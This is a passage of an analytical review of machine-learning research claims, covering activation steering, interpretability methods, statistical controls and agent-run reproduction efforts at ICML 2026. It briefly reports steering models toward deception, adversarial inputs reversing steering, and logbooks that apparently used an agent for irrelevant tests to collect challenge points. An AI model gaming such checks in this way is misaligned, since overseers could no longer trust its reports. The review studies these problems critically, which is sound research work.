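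Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour. The correlations fit that explanation, but badly written questions could also produce scattered differences, and Tan and colleagues had suggested dataset quality as a possible cause. Whichever explanation is right, the measure is useful because researchers can calculate it from data they already have. Collecting more examples probably would not help much, because about 150 were enough for a stable vector in most datasets.

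Other groups found similar weaknesses with different models and methods. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao et al., 2025) found that this kind of steering was reliable only on inputs similar to the training examples, and that adversarial inputs could reverse its effect. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models. Many of the models did not improve and some got worse, so a method that works on one or two models may not work on others.

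### Comparisons with prompting and finetuning

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with a baseline of prompting the model for the behaviour. The study tested 50 behaviours on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the intended behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
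| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did about as well as prompting in the first two groups and much worse in the others. Bas and Novak think that steering can strengthen a general tendency but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This is plausible, but they steered at only one layer and did not test whether public figures needed a different one.

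Steering also lowered the quality of the answers. Their average relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and average coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that the behaviour was usually strongest at low to moderate settings, while quality fell steadily as strength increased. The averages cover all their trials, so they may include settings that would be unreasonable in practice. Rimsky and colleagues had found only a small loss on a test of general knowledge at moderate strength, but also reported that strong steering made the text worse.

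Across the study's 50 behaviours, a larger difference between the positive and negative examples did not predict better steering (the correlation was −0.05). This seems to conflict with Braun's result, but both could be right, because Braun measured how consistent the differences were and how cleanly the two clusters separated relative to their spread. A vector can be long because the activations are generally large, even if the individual differences point in many directions.

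AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, made a broader comparison that also included finetuning. It tests whether a method can work a concept such as baseball into a model's answers to ordinary requests. As Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, explain, GPT-4o gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

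score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or 1.5. If any rating is 0, the whole score is 0. A steered model that mentions baseball in every sentence but ignores the request therefore scores 0, though it would get full marks if only the concept were scored.

Prompting did best on AxBench, followed by finetuning. Methods that steer a model through its activations did worse than both. These methods included sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features that people may be able to name. These results are a strong practical argument against using steering to introduce a topic when a company can write its own prompts.

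Jørgensen and Hansen object that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. They also argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders. With a new way of choosing and labelling features, and a separate steering strength for each one, they got results close to those of finetuning, though prompting still did better. The improvement came partly from the extra tuning, so the original AxBench result applies to one way of using sparse autoencoders rather than to everything they can do.

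Steering sometimes beats prompting. In the ICLR version of *Activation Addition*, steering turned positive film reviews negative 39.5% of the time, compared with 26.5% for a prompt, although the steered text was clumsier. Steering may also have advantages that AxBench does not measure. According to Tan and colleagues, *Representation Engineering* reported that steering withstood attacks that defeated prompts and finetuning. Hao and colleagues' tests with hostile inputs give reason to doubt that steering is this robust in general.

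### Whether the early papers claimed too much

A defender of the early papers could reply that they claimed only that steering can work, which the later tests support. Braun and colleagues found a positive average effect with every type of prompt, and some behaviours were consistently easy to steer. A paper that introduces a method does not have to show that it works everywhere, and its title may tell readers which model was tested, as Rimsky and colleagues' title does by naming Llama 2.

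This defence suits *Inference-Time Intervention* best. Its abstract limits the main result to particular models and one benchmark, suggests only that language models "may" represent how likely a statement is to be true, and mentions that the method can reduce helpfulness. One could object to the phrase "minimally invasive", but the central claim is a measured result, and none of the later studies discussed here reran that experiment. Tan and Braun both tested a different method, so their findings are a reason to be cautious about Li and colleagues' method but don't show that it fails.

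The defence is weaker for contrastive activation addition. Rimsky and colleagues wrote that their method allows "precise control" over how strongly a model shows a behaviour. This is accurate only for averages, and only for behaviours that are easy to steer. If steering shifts the answers to a third of the questions the wrong way, control over an individual answer is not precise, even when the average rises smoothly with steering strength.

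*Activation Addition* began with the boldest wording. Its announcement, *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, described "surprisingly broad control" that did not damage the model's performance on unrelated text. The ICLR version claims only that performance is "sometimes" preserved. *Representation Engineering* states that traits such as honesty "can also be controlled", which literally means only that control is possible. Because the statement names no model and gives no failure rate, readers could easily take it to mean that honesty is now under control.

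### What reviewers could have noticed

An award or spotlight label doesn't show whether any of a paper's reviewers raised the problems that later tests found. The paper itself gives a better idea of what a careful reader could have noticed.

Braun points out that a table in the contrastive activation addition paper reports small average effects and low reliability for several datasets. A reviewer who studied that table had good reason to question the paper's claim of "precise control". However, the paper did not show how effects varied from one question to the next. Tan and colleagues say that none of the earlier steering papers they examined had studied this variation, and that the lack of error bars may have led to overly optimistic claims.

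A reviewer could have asked for those results, and they could have been provided easily. In the honesty paper, the number of false answers fell from 200 to 110 out of 500. Steering might have prevented 90 false answers and caused none, or prevented 130 and caused 40. The authors could have found out during the rebuttal by comparing the two sets of answers they already had, without running the model again. The bias towards "A" or "Yes" would have been harder to suspect, because such a paper could truthfully say that the answers had been balanced.

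Reviewers can notice missing comparisons more easily. In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers tested most steering methods on datasets made for those methods, often without using earlier datasets or common benchmarks. Reviewers could have asked each time for a well-written prompt as a baseline, even though they could not have known AxBench's results.

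Once a method had become popular, correction came fairly quickly. Tan and colleagues released their results seven months after the preprint on contrastive activation addition, and a month before the ACL meeting where that paper received its awards. The reviewers had presumably finished by then, so they could not have used the results. AxBench followed five months after the meeting. *Inference-Time Intervention* had been public for 13 months when Tan's study appeared, but that study did not directly retest it.

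Conferences published several of the corrections. Tan and colleagues presented their paper at NeurIPS 2024, after an earlier version appeared at an ICML workshop. The studies by Braun and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues appeared at ICLR workshops in 2025. ACL accepted *Steering off Course* for its main conference in 2025, a year after honouring the paper on contrastive activation addition. Reviewers at these venues were evidently willing to accept negative results about a popular method, at least when the studies were large and offered some explanation for the method's failures.

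These four works cannot show how often reviewers accept unsound steering papers. They are famous, and researchers are more likely to retest widely used methods. Only two of the four are confirmed to have been accepted. Nobody might ever criticize an obscure steering paper with the same faults, so seven months is probably far too short an estimate of the time needed to correct it.

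## Interpretability claims: what reviewers accepted and what later tests found

A steering method's failure shows up in the model's answers, but a wrong explanation of how a model works can go unnoticed because it may sound sensible and fit every experiment in the paper that proposed it. Researchers have had to invent separate tests for such explanations, and four influential methods looked weaker after those tests than they had at publication. In a fifth case, reviewers found part of the problem before the paper was published.

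### Saliency maps on networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map is a heat map over an image that shows which pixels mattered most to a network's classification. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a slightly brighter pixel would change the network's score for a label such as "bird". Guided backpropagation (2014) discards negative values at each step of that calculation, which gives cleaner pictures. Integrated gradients (2017) adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. People often judged these methods by eye, and a method seemed to work if its map outlined the bird.

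In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on anything the network had learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps after each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the images, and compared the maps with those from normal training.

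Plain gradient maps changed a great deal when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without any training. A neat outline of a bird in one of these maps therefore gave information about the photograph but very little about the network.

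For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The bird was still visible after they had randomized several layers. But each pixel's value also has a sign, which shows whether the pixel counts for or against "bird". When the researchers included the signs, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once.

They had learned this distinction partly from their critics. A workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped develop integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that the similarity came from ignoring the attributions' signs and counting pixels that were blank to begin with. The longer paper, which NeurIPS accepted that year, addressed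 their objections.

The public NIPS reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) are careful. One reviewer noticed that two sets of images that should have differed were identical pixel for pixel, and that the paper described guided backpropagation incorrectly. The published version describes it correctly. A second reviewer rated the paper marginally below acceptance because it lacked measurements that would have been easy to obtain. The third doubted the shuffled-label test, since the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorise one. This reviewer raised the score to 8 after the rebuttal but still wanted a fuller discussion of that test.

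Later work also found weaknesses in the sanity checks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) showed that the results of the random-weight test depend on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) added that uninformative, noisy maps can score well on such tests.

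Adebayo's main observation still holds, because a saliency map that looks the same for a random network as for a trained one can't by itself show what the trained network has learned. The ranking of methods is much less secure. Later tests also rest on their own assumptions and can be wrong.

### Finding a fact and editing it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) asked where a language model stores facts. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In causal tracing, researchers add noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" until the model no longer gives that answer. They then restore the original activations at one place in the network and measure how much the answer's probability recovers. If the probability of "Seattle" is normally 90%, falls to 10% with the noise, and returns to 50% when they restore one layer,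 that layer's tracing effect is 40 percentage points.

Tracing pointed to the feed-forward modules in the middle layers, the parts of a model that process each word separately. Meng's group then edited the weights of one such module to give the model a false fact. The model used it in differently worded prompts, and its answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2022, with its conclusion that facts correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations".

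The edit's success shows only that changing this layer works. Changing another might work just as well, so the success does not confirm the tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) lists 14 earlier works that checked a location by editing it, and points out that such a check does not show whether edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger, or whether the edited location is necessary or the best one.

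Hase's group measured the tracing effect and editing success for the same facts. In the ordinary task of replacing one fact with another, tracing did not help in choosing which layer to edit. In one variant of the task the two measures were related, but the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing effect did. Their preprint appeared 11 months after Meng's, and NeurIPS accepted it in 2023.

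This finding undermines the inference that a fact is stored wherever an edit can change it, which matters to anyone who hopes to remove dangerous knowledge by finding where it is stored. Tracing might still find the right place, since an edit to a later layer could override a fact stored in an earlier one.

A reviewer could have asked for the comparison without requiring any new theory, since the paper already had methods for both measurements. The comparison would have taken more computing, because it required editing each fact at many layers.

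### Patching a direction

Patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. In subspace patching, researchers copy only the part of the activations that lies along one or a few chosen directions. Some methods use training to find the directions that change the answer most effectively. Wu and colleagues used such a method to study how the language model Alpaca solves a simple numerical task, in a paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2023.

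Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that a patch can change the answer by a route that the model does not normally use. A tiny network is enough to see how. It takes a number *x* and computes three internal values:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

The network outputs *x*, and this output comes entirely from the third value. The first value also holds *x* but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output strongly, but it is always zero.

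Now run the network on 1, which gives *h* = (1, 0, 1), and copy in the part of the run on 5 that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0). The component along that direction is the average of the first two values, which is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second. The patch therefore adds 2 to both values:

(1, 0, 1) → (3, 2, 1)

output = 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The patch took information from a disconnected value and passed it through a dormant one, without changing the value that the network uses. The output is still exactly what it would be if the input had been 5, so the direction looks like the place where the network stores *x*.

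A simple check is to patch only the second value in this direction, since the first does not affect the output. The second value is zero in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same pattern in GPT-2, where the effect disappeared when they patched only the part of a direction that could affect the output. They also suggested that this could explain the puzzle about facts, since an edit may work at a layer that does not store the fact if it opens a dormant route there.

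Wu and colleagues responded two months later in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered explanations most researchers would accept. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov's group had trained and evaluated the directions, but agreed that the examples had been useful to the field.

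The two groups disagree partly about what an explanation is for. A dormant route may serve researchers who want to change a model's answer, but it misleads those who want to know how the model works without intervention. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) agree with Makelov's group that the route is misleading for the latter purpose. They conclude that a successful edit of this kind does not identify the model's natural mechanism. I find the logic convincing, but it does not establish how many published results depend on dormant routes.

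### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite an activation vector as a short sum:

**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and most of the *z* values are zero for any given word. Researchers hope that each direction is a concept the model itself uses. In 2023 Anthropic published an article on its own website that reported features for DNA sequences, legal language and other concepts in a small model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), from another group, had appeared as a preprint shortly before, and ICLR accepted it for 2024. It reported that these features were easier to interpret than directions found in other ways.

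Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses, so researchers rely on indirect scores. In the most common one, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "words about deadlines". A model then uses the description to guess which new passages will activate the feature. A high score means that the description predicts well when the feature activates, but it does not show that the model being studied uses the feature for anything.

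#### Random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the old test for saliency maps to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights, then scored the interpretability of 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained one. When the researchers also fed in fresh noise for every word, scores fell to roughly chance, which shows that the scoring procedure could detect features derived from pure noise.

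A random network can produce describable features because its input is ordinary text. If the word "deadline" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, an autoencoder can still find a direction for that word several random layers later. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, a difference the standard score did not measure.

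Anthropic's 2023 article included a random control for its one-layer model, and the trained model clearly did better. ICLR's reviewers could have asked Huben's group for the same control. The result might well have supported the paper, because Huben's group used small Pythia models and Heap's group found a larger gap between trained and random models at small sizes than at large ones, though the same control could still fail on larger models.

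Heap's group originally titled its preprint *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The version ICLR accepted for 2026 has a title about metrics, which fits the evidence better. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores for a GPT-2 with random weights, but the features from that model did not reappear when the researchers trained a new autoencoder from a different starting point. Checking whether features reappear may therefore reveal problems that the description score does not.

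#### Simple baselines

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features help with a practical job. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising a front-page headline. Some probes used the features and others used the raw activations.

Picking the best of many autoencoder probes after seeing the test results would have given those probes an unfair advantage, so the researchers simulated a practitioner who chooses a method for each task using separate validation data. They compared the practitioner's results with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having those probes available slightly lowered average performance. Autoencoders gave no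 consistent benefit when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often did worse when the test examples differed from the training ones.

The researchers had expected a benefit in the difficult conditions. They also found several uses that looked promising, such as spotting mislabelled data, until they built a better baseline that did the same job. A reviewer who sees only the first comparison cannot know that a better baseline would erase the advantage. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar case. Autoencoder classifiers beat probes that read only the last word, but much of the apparent advantage disappeared against probes that could read the whole passage.

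#### Partly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. They began with artificial data, in which each data point was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its data fairly well using mostly the wrong directions.

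For real language models, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on recognising a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making a targeted change to a fact.

"Close to random" is looser than it sounds, however. The best of these baselines had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Such a direction can be written as:

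**d** = 0.8 × (random part) + 0.6 × (learned part)

The squares of 0.8 and 0.6 are 0.64 and 0.36, so training could still determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length.

Results were more mixed when Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely. In one setting, accuracy at recognising a concept from one feature still matched the ordinary autoencoder at 0.70, probably because some of the 73,728 features will fit almost any concept by luck. The score for changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. In another type of autoencoder, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Training the directions clearly has some benefit, though it barely changes several popular scores.

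In their paper, which ICML accepted in 2026, Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for one or two of these controls during a rebuttal.

#### Where the evidence stands

By late 2026 researchers were applying such controls to their own results. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect whether a model had gone through supervised finetuning. The detected change was 15.9 standard deviations from what different training runs would produce by chance, and 16.4 when random directions replaced the trained ones. The detector works, but the paper acknowledges that this result is not evidence about the autoencoder's features.

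The comparison can also favour trained features. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, a probe with 107 trained features did better than probes with 107 or 408 random directions. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Two of its measures failed several checks, and Chanin advises researchers to stop using them. The others were noisier than people had assumed, so small differences between autoencoders in published tables may mean little.

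Taken together, this is strong evidence that a high interpretability score doesn't show that a feature is part of the model's own computation. It is much weaker evidence that the features are not. For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe. They see a better case for sparse autoencoders when researchers do not yet know what to look for and want a reusable set of features to explore. That is a narrower use than the early papers encouraged people to hope for, and still a valuable one for finding hypotheses to test. (AxBench, discussed above, gives a similarly mixed picture for steering.)

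### A case in which reviewers improved the claim

Wang et al. (2023), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word. They attributed this to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups with different functions, such as detecting that "John" appears twice. The paper was one of the first on mechanistic interpretability at a leading conference.

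One ICLR reviewer noticed that the submission defined the task more broadly than it tested it. It defined the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", but the experiments measured only whether the model gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John". If the logits were 3 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 5 for "the", the model would pass the test even though "the" was a more likely continuation than "Mary". The authors clarified the definition.

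The same reviewer questioned how the paper compared the circuit with the full model. Wang's group averaged the difference between the two names' logits over many sentences, once for the model and once for the circuit. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel out:

| | Full model | Circuit alone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Sentence 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

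In this invented example, the averages match even though the circuit is wrong by 3 on each sentence. The real circuit also does much worse if one averages the size of the gaps. The original measure is defensible for explaining the model's general tendency to prefer the right name, but it does not establish that the circuit reproduces the model's behavior on individual sentences.

The program chairs asked the authors to discuss limitations more critically and tone down unsupported claims. The published abstract says that the circuit did well on three tests, but that those tests "also point to remaining gaps in our understanding". Someone who helped with the rebuttal later cited these reviews as a reason for thinking better of academic peer review.

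A stricter method, which researchers developed partly in response to this paper, later suggested that the circuit was missing important parts. Reviewers didn't catch this, and they couldn't have applied the method at the time. The reviewer did catch a gap between a definition and a measurement, which was visible in the paper itself. The honesty paper's missing refusal counts are a similar fault.

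### The argument over statistical controls

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. The scanner had recorded thousands of tiny regions, and with that many tests, some will look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a deeper one.

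The paper begins with its own version of the salmon experiment, using a language model called BERT with entirely random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activations that correlated with whether the sentence was positive. They found some, and a probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. The correlations are the easier problem, because about ten of every 200 tests at the usual 5% threshold will succeed by luck, and standard corrections for multiple tests remove most of them. The probe's success is real, but it reflects information in the words themselves rather than anything the network has learned.

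To deal with this, the paper recommends comparing each result with the same analysis on deliberately altered systems, such as networks with random weights. With *B* altered systems, the usual calculation is:

*p* = (1 + number of altered systems that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

Twenty altered systems are enough to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, because a result that beats all of them has a *p* of 1/21, or 0.048. For the honesty paper, these could be 20 random vectors, but beating them all would not show whether the paper's vector made the model honest or cautious.

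The remaining doubt is the more serious problem, because if two explanations both predict every result collected so far, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. The paper argues that it is common in interpretability, partly because large networks often have several routes to the same answer. Researchers can either run a different kind of experiment, such as one in which the honesty and caution explanations predict opposite results, or acknowledge that both remain possible.

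The paper also answers several objections. Some researchers think the field needs better methods, not more statistics. The paper replies that many recent improvements, including random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced one method at a time. Others would judge an explanation only by whether it is useful. The paper accepts usefulness as a goal but points out that testing for it without a control can also produce a false positive. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

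I think the advice to run random controls is sound, but the general diagnosis is less certain. These controls take little effort and have changed how people read a series of results, but the history of saliency maps suggests that researchers shouldn't treat them as an automatic test. A random network can share real structure with a trained one, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge, and whether a method passes may depend on the images or text researchers choose. A result can also beat a random control and still be wrong for another reason.

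### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did reviewers raise the problem? | Time from first release to challenge | Where the challenge appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Unconfirmed | About 3 years | ICLR workshop, then NeurIPS 2018 |
| Locating facts by tracing | Unconfirmed | 11 months | NeurIPS 2023 |
| Subspace patching in Alpaca | Unconfirmed | 6 months | Preprint, then ICLR 2024; disputed |
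| Sparse autoencoder features | Unconfirmed | 16 months | ICML 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026 |
| Circuit in GPT-2 small | Yes, in part | During review | ICLR 2023 |

A paper's acceptance does not show whether a reviewer noticed a problem but failed to persuade the others, so most of the second column is unconfirmed. The challenges also vary in what they dispute. Makelov's group questioned a method but did not show that the Alpaca result was false, and much of the work on sparse autoencoders casts doubt on the scores more than on the features.

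As with the steering papers, five cases chosen because they are well known cannot give an error rate, and the times in the table are probably shorter than usual. The list also leaves out claims that passed checks that drew little attention. Neel Nanda is an author of both the patching critique and the probing study, so the challenges may depend on a few unusually active people.

These cases show that leading conferences have accepted influential interpretability papers before anyone had run an important and fairly simple comparison. As with steering, the same conferences later published the comparison. To learn how common the problem is, someone would have to run the missing controls on a random sample of accepted interpretability papers, including uncited ones.

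## Attempts to reproduce accepted papers

Nobody has run the missing controls on a random sample of accepted interpretability papers. The closest effort in scale took place in the summer of 2026, when 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims in papers that ICML had just accepted. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, organised the event with the research site alphaXiv. Anyone could join, choose a paper and publish the results.

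Most of these attempts were reproductions, which check a published result by running the original code on the original data, or a close rebuild of them. Replication tests a claim with a new implementation, other models or other data, so a steering result can reproduce perfectly and still fail to replicate.

### The ICML 2026 challenge

The challenge ran from 15 July to 2 August. Participants published 6,816 logbooks, which record what their agents ran. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* gives the results for the 2,226 papers they examined. The categories in the table overlap.

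| Result | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

Abid also gives a total of 35,908 claims. The two leading participants had a little over five claims per logbook, so this total probably includes each claim once for every logbook in which it was tested.

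A paper counts toward the 23% if even one of its claims fails. If every claim were true and the process wrongly falsified 5% of them at random, a paper with five claims would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of at least one false alarm. The average paper had three logbooks, so an even lower error rate could produce the same total.

Some of the problems were real, though. Participants found a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function in the code that did not match the one in the theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler added to make inputs the same length. Other claims held in short runs but failed in longer ones. Abid reports that several authors confirmed the findings and began correcting their papers.

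### Claims, verdicts and points

In Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, each paper had a list of its main claims. Under the instructions for agents, a script turned this list into a logbook with one page per claim, where the agent recorded its commands, results and computing costs. If the authors had released no code, the agent had to rebuild the experiment from the paper.

An automated judge running the language model GLM-5.2 then gave each claim a verdict. Hugging Face awarded two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a "toy" test at reduced scale or scope, and none otherwise. Awarding equal points for reproduction and falsification was sensible because it gave participants no reason to prefer either result.

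Participants had a reason to work fast. The leader published 363 logbooks and the runner-up 352, or between 18 and 20 a day each. Computing was also scarce, since Hugging Face gave free credit to only the first 750 participants, $20 each.

Participants could also get full marks after replacing a paper's model with a similar open one, provided the model was not the paper's own contribution. This is reasonable for a paper about software that happens to call a commercial chatbot. It would be a mistake for the invented honesty paper, because building the vector in another model would test whether the method generalises without checking the original result.

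### A test that missed the claim

"Training–Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs", an ICML paper, is about language models that process very long inputs in segments. JIghomena, a participant in the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested it by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 ten problems from MATH-500, a set of competition math questions, with two attempts at each. The model solved 30% of them.

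This experiment did not use the paper's method, and its result would have been the same whether the paper's claims were true or false. The justification in the logbook was that most of the conference's language-model papers claim better accuracy or something similar. The participant labelled the test toy-scale and expected two points for it. In a second logbook, JIghomena gave the same model five mathematics problems to test a benchmark for recommending AI agents, and expected five points.

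The equivalent for the honesty paper would be to ask an unsteered model some factual questions and report the score. A small test can still be useful if it tests the claim itself. For example, steering the original model on 50 of the paper's 500 questions would provide a rough check of the paper's claim about steering.

### One claim, two verdicts

After the challenge, a commenter replying to the runner-up, ProCreations, rebuilt the leaderboard from its public files. In 240 papers, the commenter found 405 claims that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. For 142 of ProCreations' 267 falsifications, the judge had accepted another participant's verification of the same claim.

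The commenter examined one such claim, a mathematical corollary that covers values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested the corollary at 2/3 with 60 network widths and found that it failed. Another participant tested four values from 0.1 to 0.5 at three widths, saw a near miss at 0.66, and attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both conclusions because each matched the evidence in its own logbook. ProCreations ran the better test, because a single failure at a value the corollary covers refutes it.

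Falsifications can be wrong too. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports that the organisers withdrew one after finding that the participant had compared running times in different units. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge had instructions to distrust the agents' own assessments and that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. But the contradictory verdicts remained in the public files.

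The results also depended heavily on who did the work. The judge marked 91% of the leader's claims as verified, while barely half of all the papers in the challenge had at least one verified claim. The leader may have picked papers that were easy to check, but skill and persistence could also explain much of the gap.

### Why an unverified claim may still be true

A claim can go unverified because it is false, the authors left out a file, the experiment costs too much, or the agent gave up. One entry listed by Hugging Face ends with the verdict that a paper's headline figure "does not reproduce at reduced scale". The mention of scale is an honest qualification, because a smaller experiment may fail to show an effect that needs more data.

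Dong and colleagues tried to separate these causes at STAI-X, a 2026 conference where 36 accepted papers had to pass a code check before publication. Authors first declared which tables and figures their code should reproduce and what might prevent it. An AI agent then checked 133 results and failed to reproduce 85. In 68 of those cases, it judged that the authors had nothing to fix, for instance because they had already disclosed that the data were private or that the full run would take too long. Three of the 48 successful checks still led to a request for clarification or repair.

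Human reviewers approved 20 requests to authors. They closed all 20 after replies, new code and further checks, although some results remained unverified. These authors had a strong incentive to cooperate, because an open request would have kept their paper out of the proceedings. Authors whose papers are already published have less reason to answer.

Agents also fail to reproduce results when nothing is missing. Salunkhe and colleagues asked four AI agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, using whatever the authors had released and a fixed amount of computing.

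| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 27% |
| No code, so the agent had to write it | 15% |

The researchers had confirmed that the necessary files were available for the papers in the top row, but every agent failed on most of them. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing allowance, so most agents stopped long before they had to. The study did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which might do considerably better. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. Those were different papers, but the higher success rate suggests that many of the failures were due to the agents rather than the papers.

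Well-funded attempts also fail to reproduce many claims. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined the 168 papers that ICML chose for talks in 2026, the top 0.7% of submissions. SAI completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers and more than 80% in eight. The median cost of fully reproducing a paper was about $8,900, and for 17 papers it exceeded $100,000.

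Broken software, missing files and incomplete instructions caused many of the failures. These problems do not make a claim false, and SAI did not compare the talks with ordinary accepted papers, so its results cannot show whether ICML chose the talks well. They do show that outsiders cannot always rerun work selected for a talk.

### Checking code without running it

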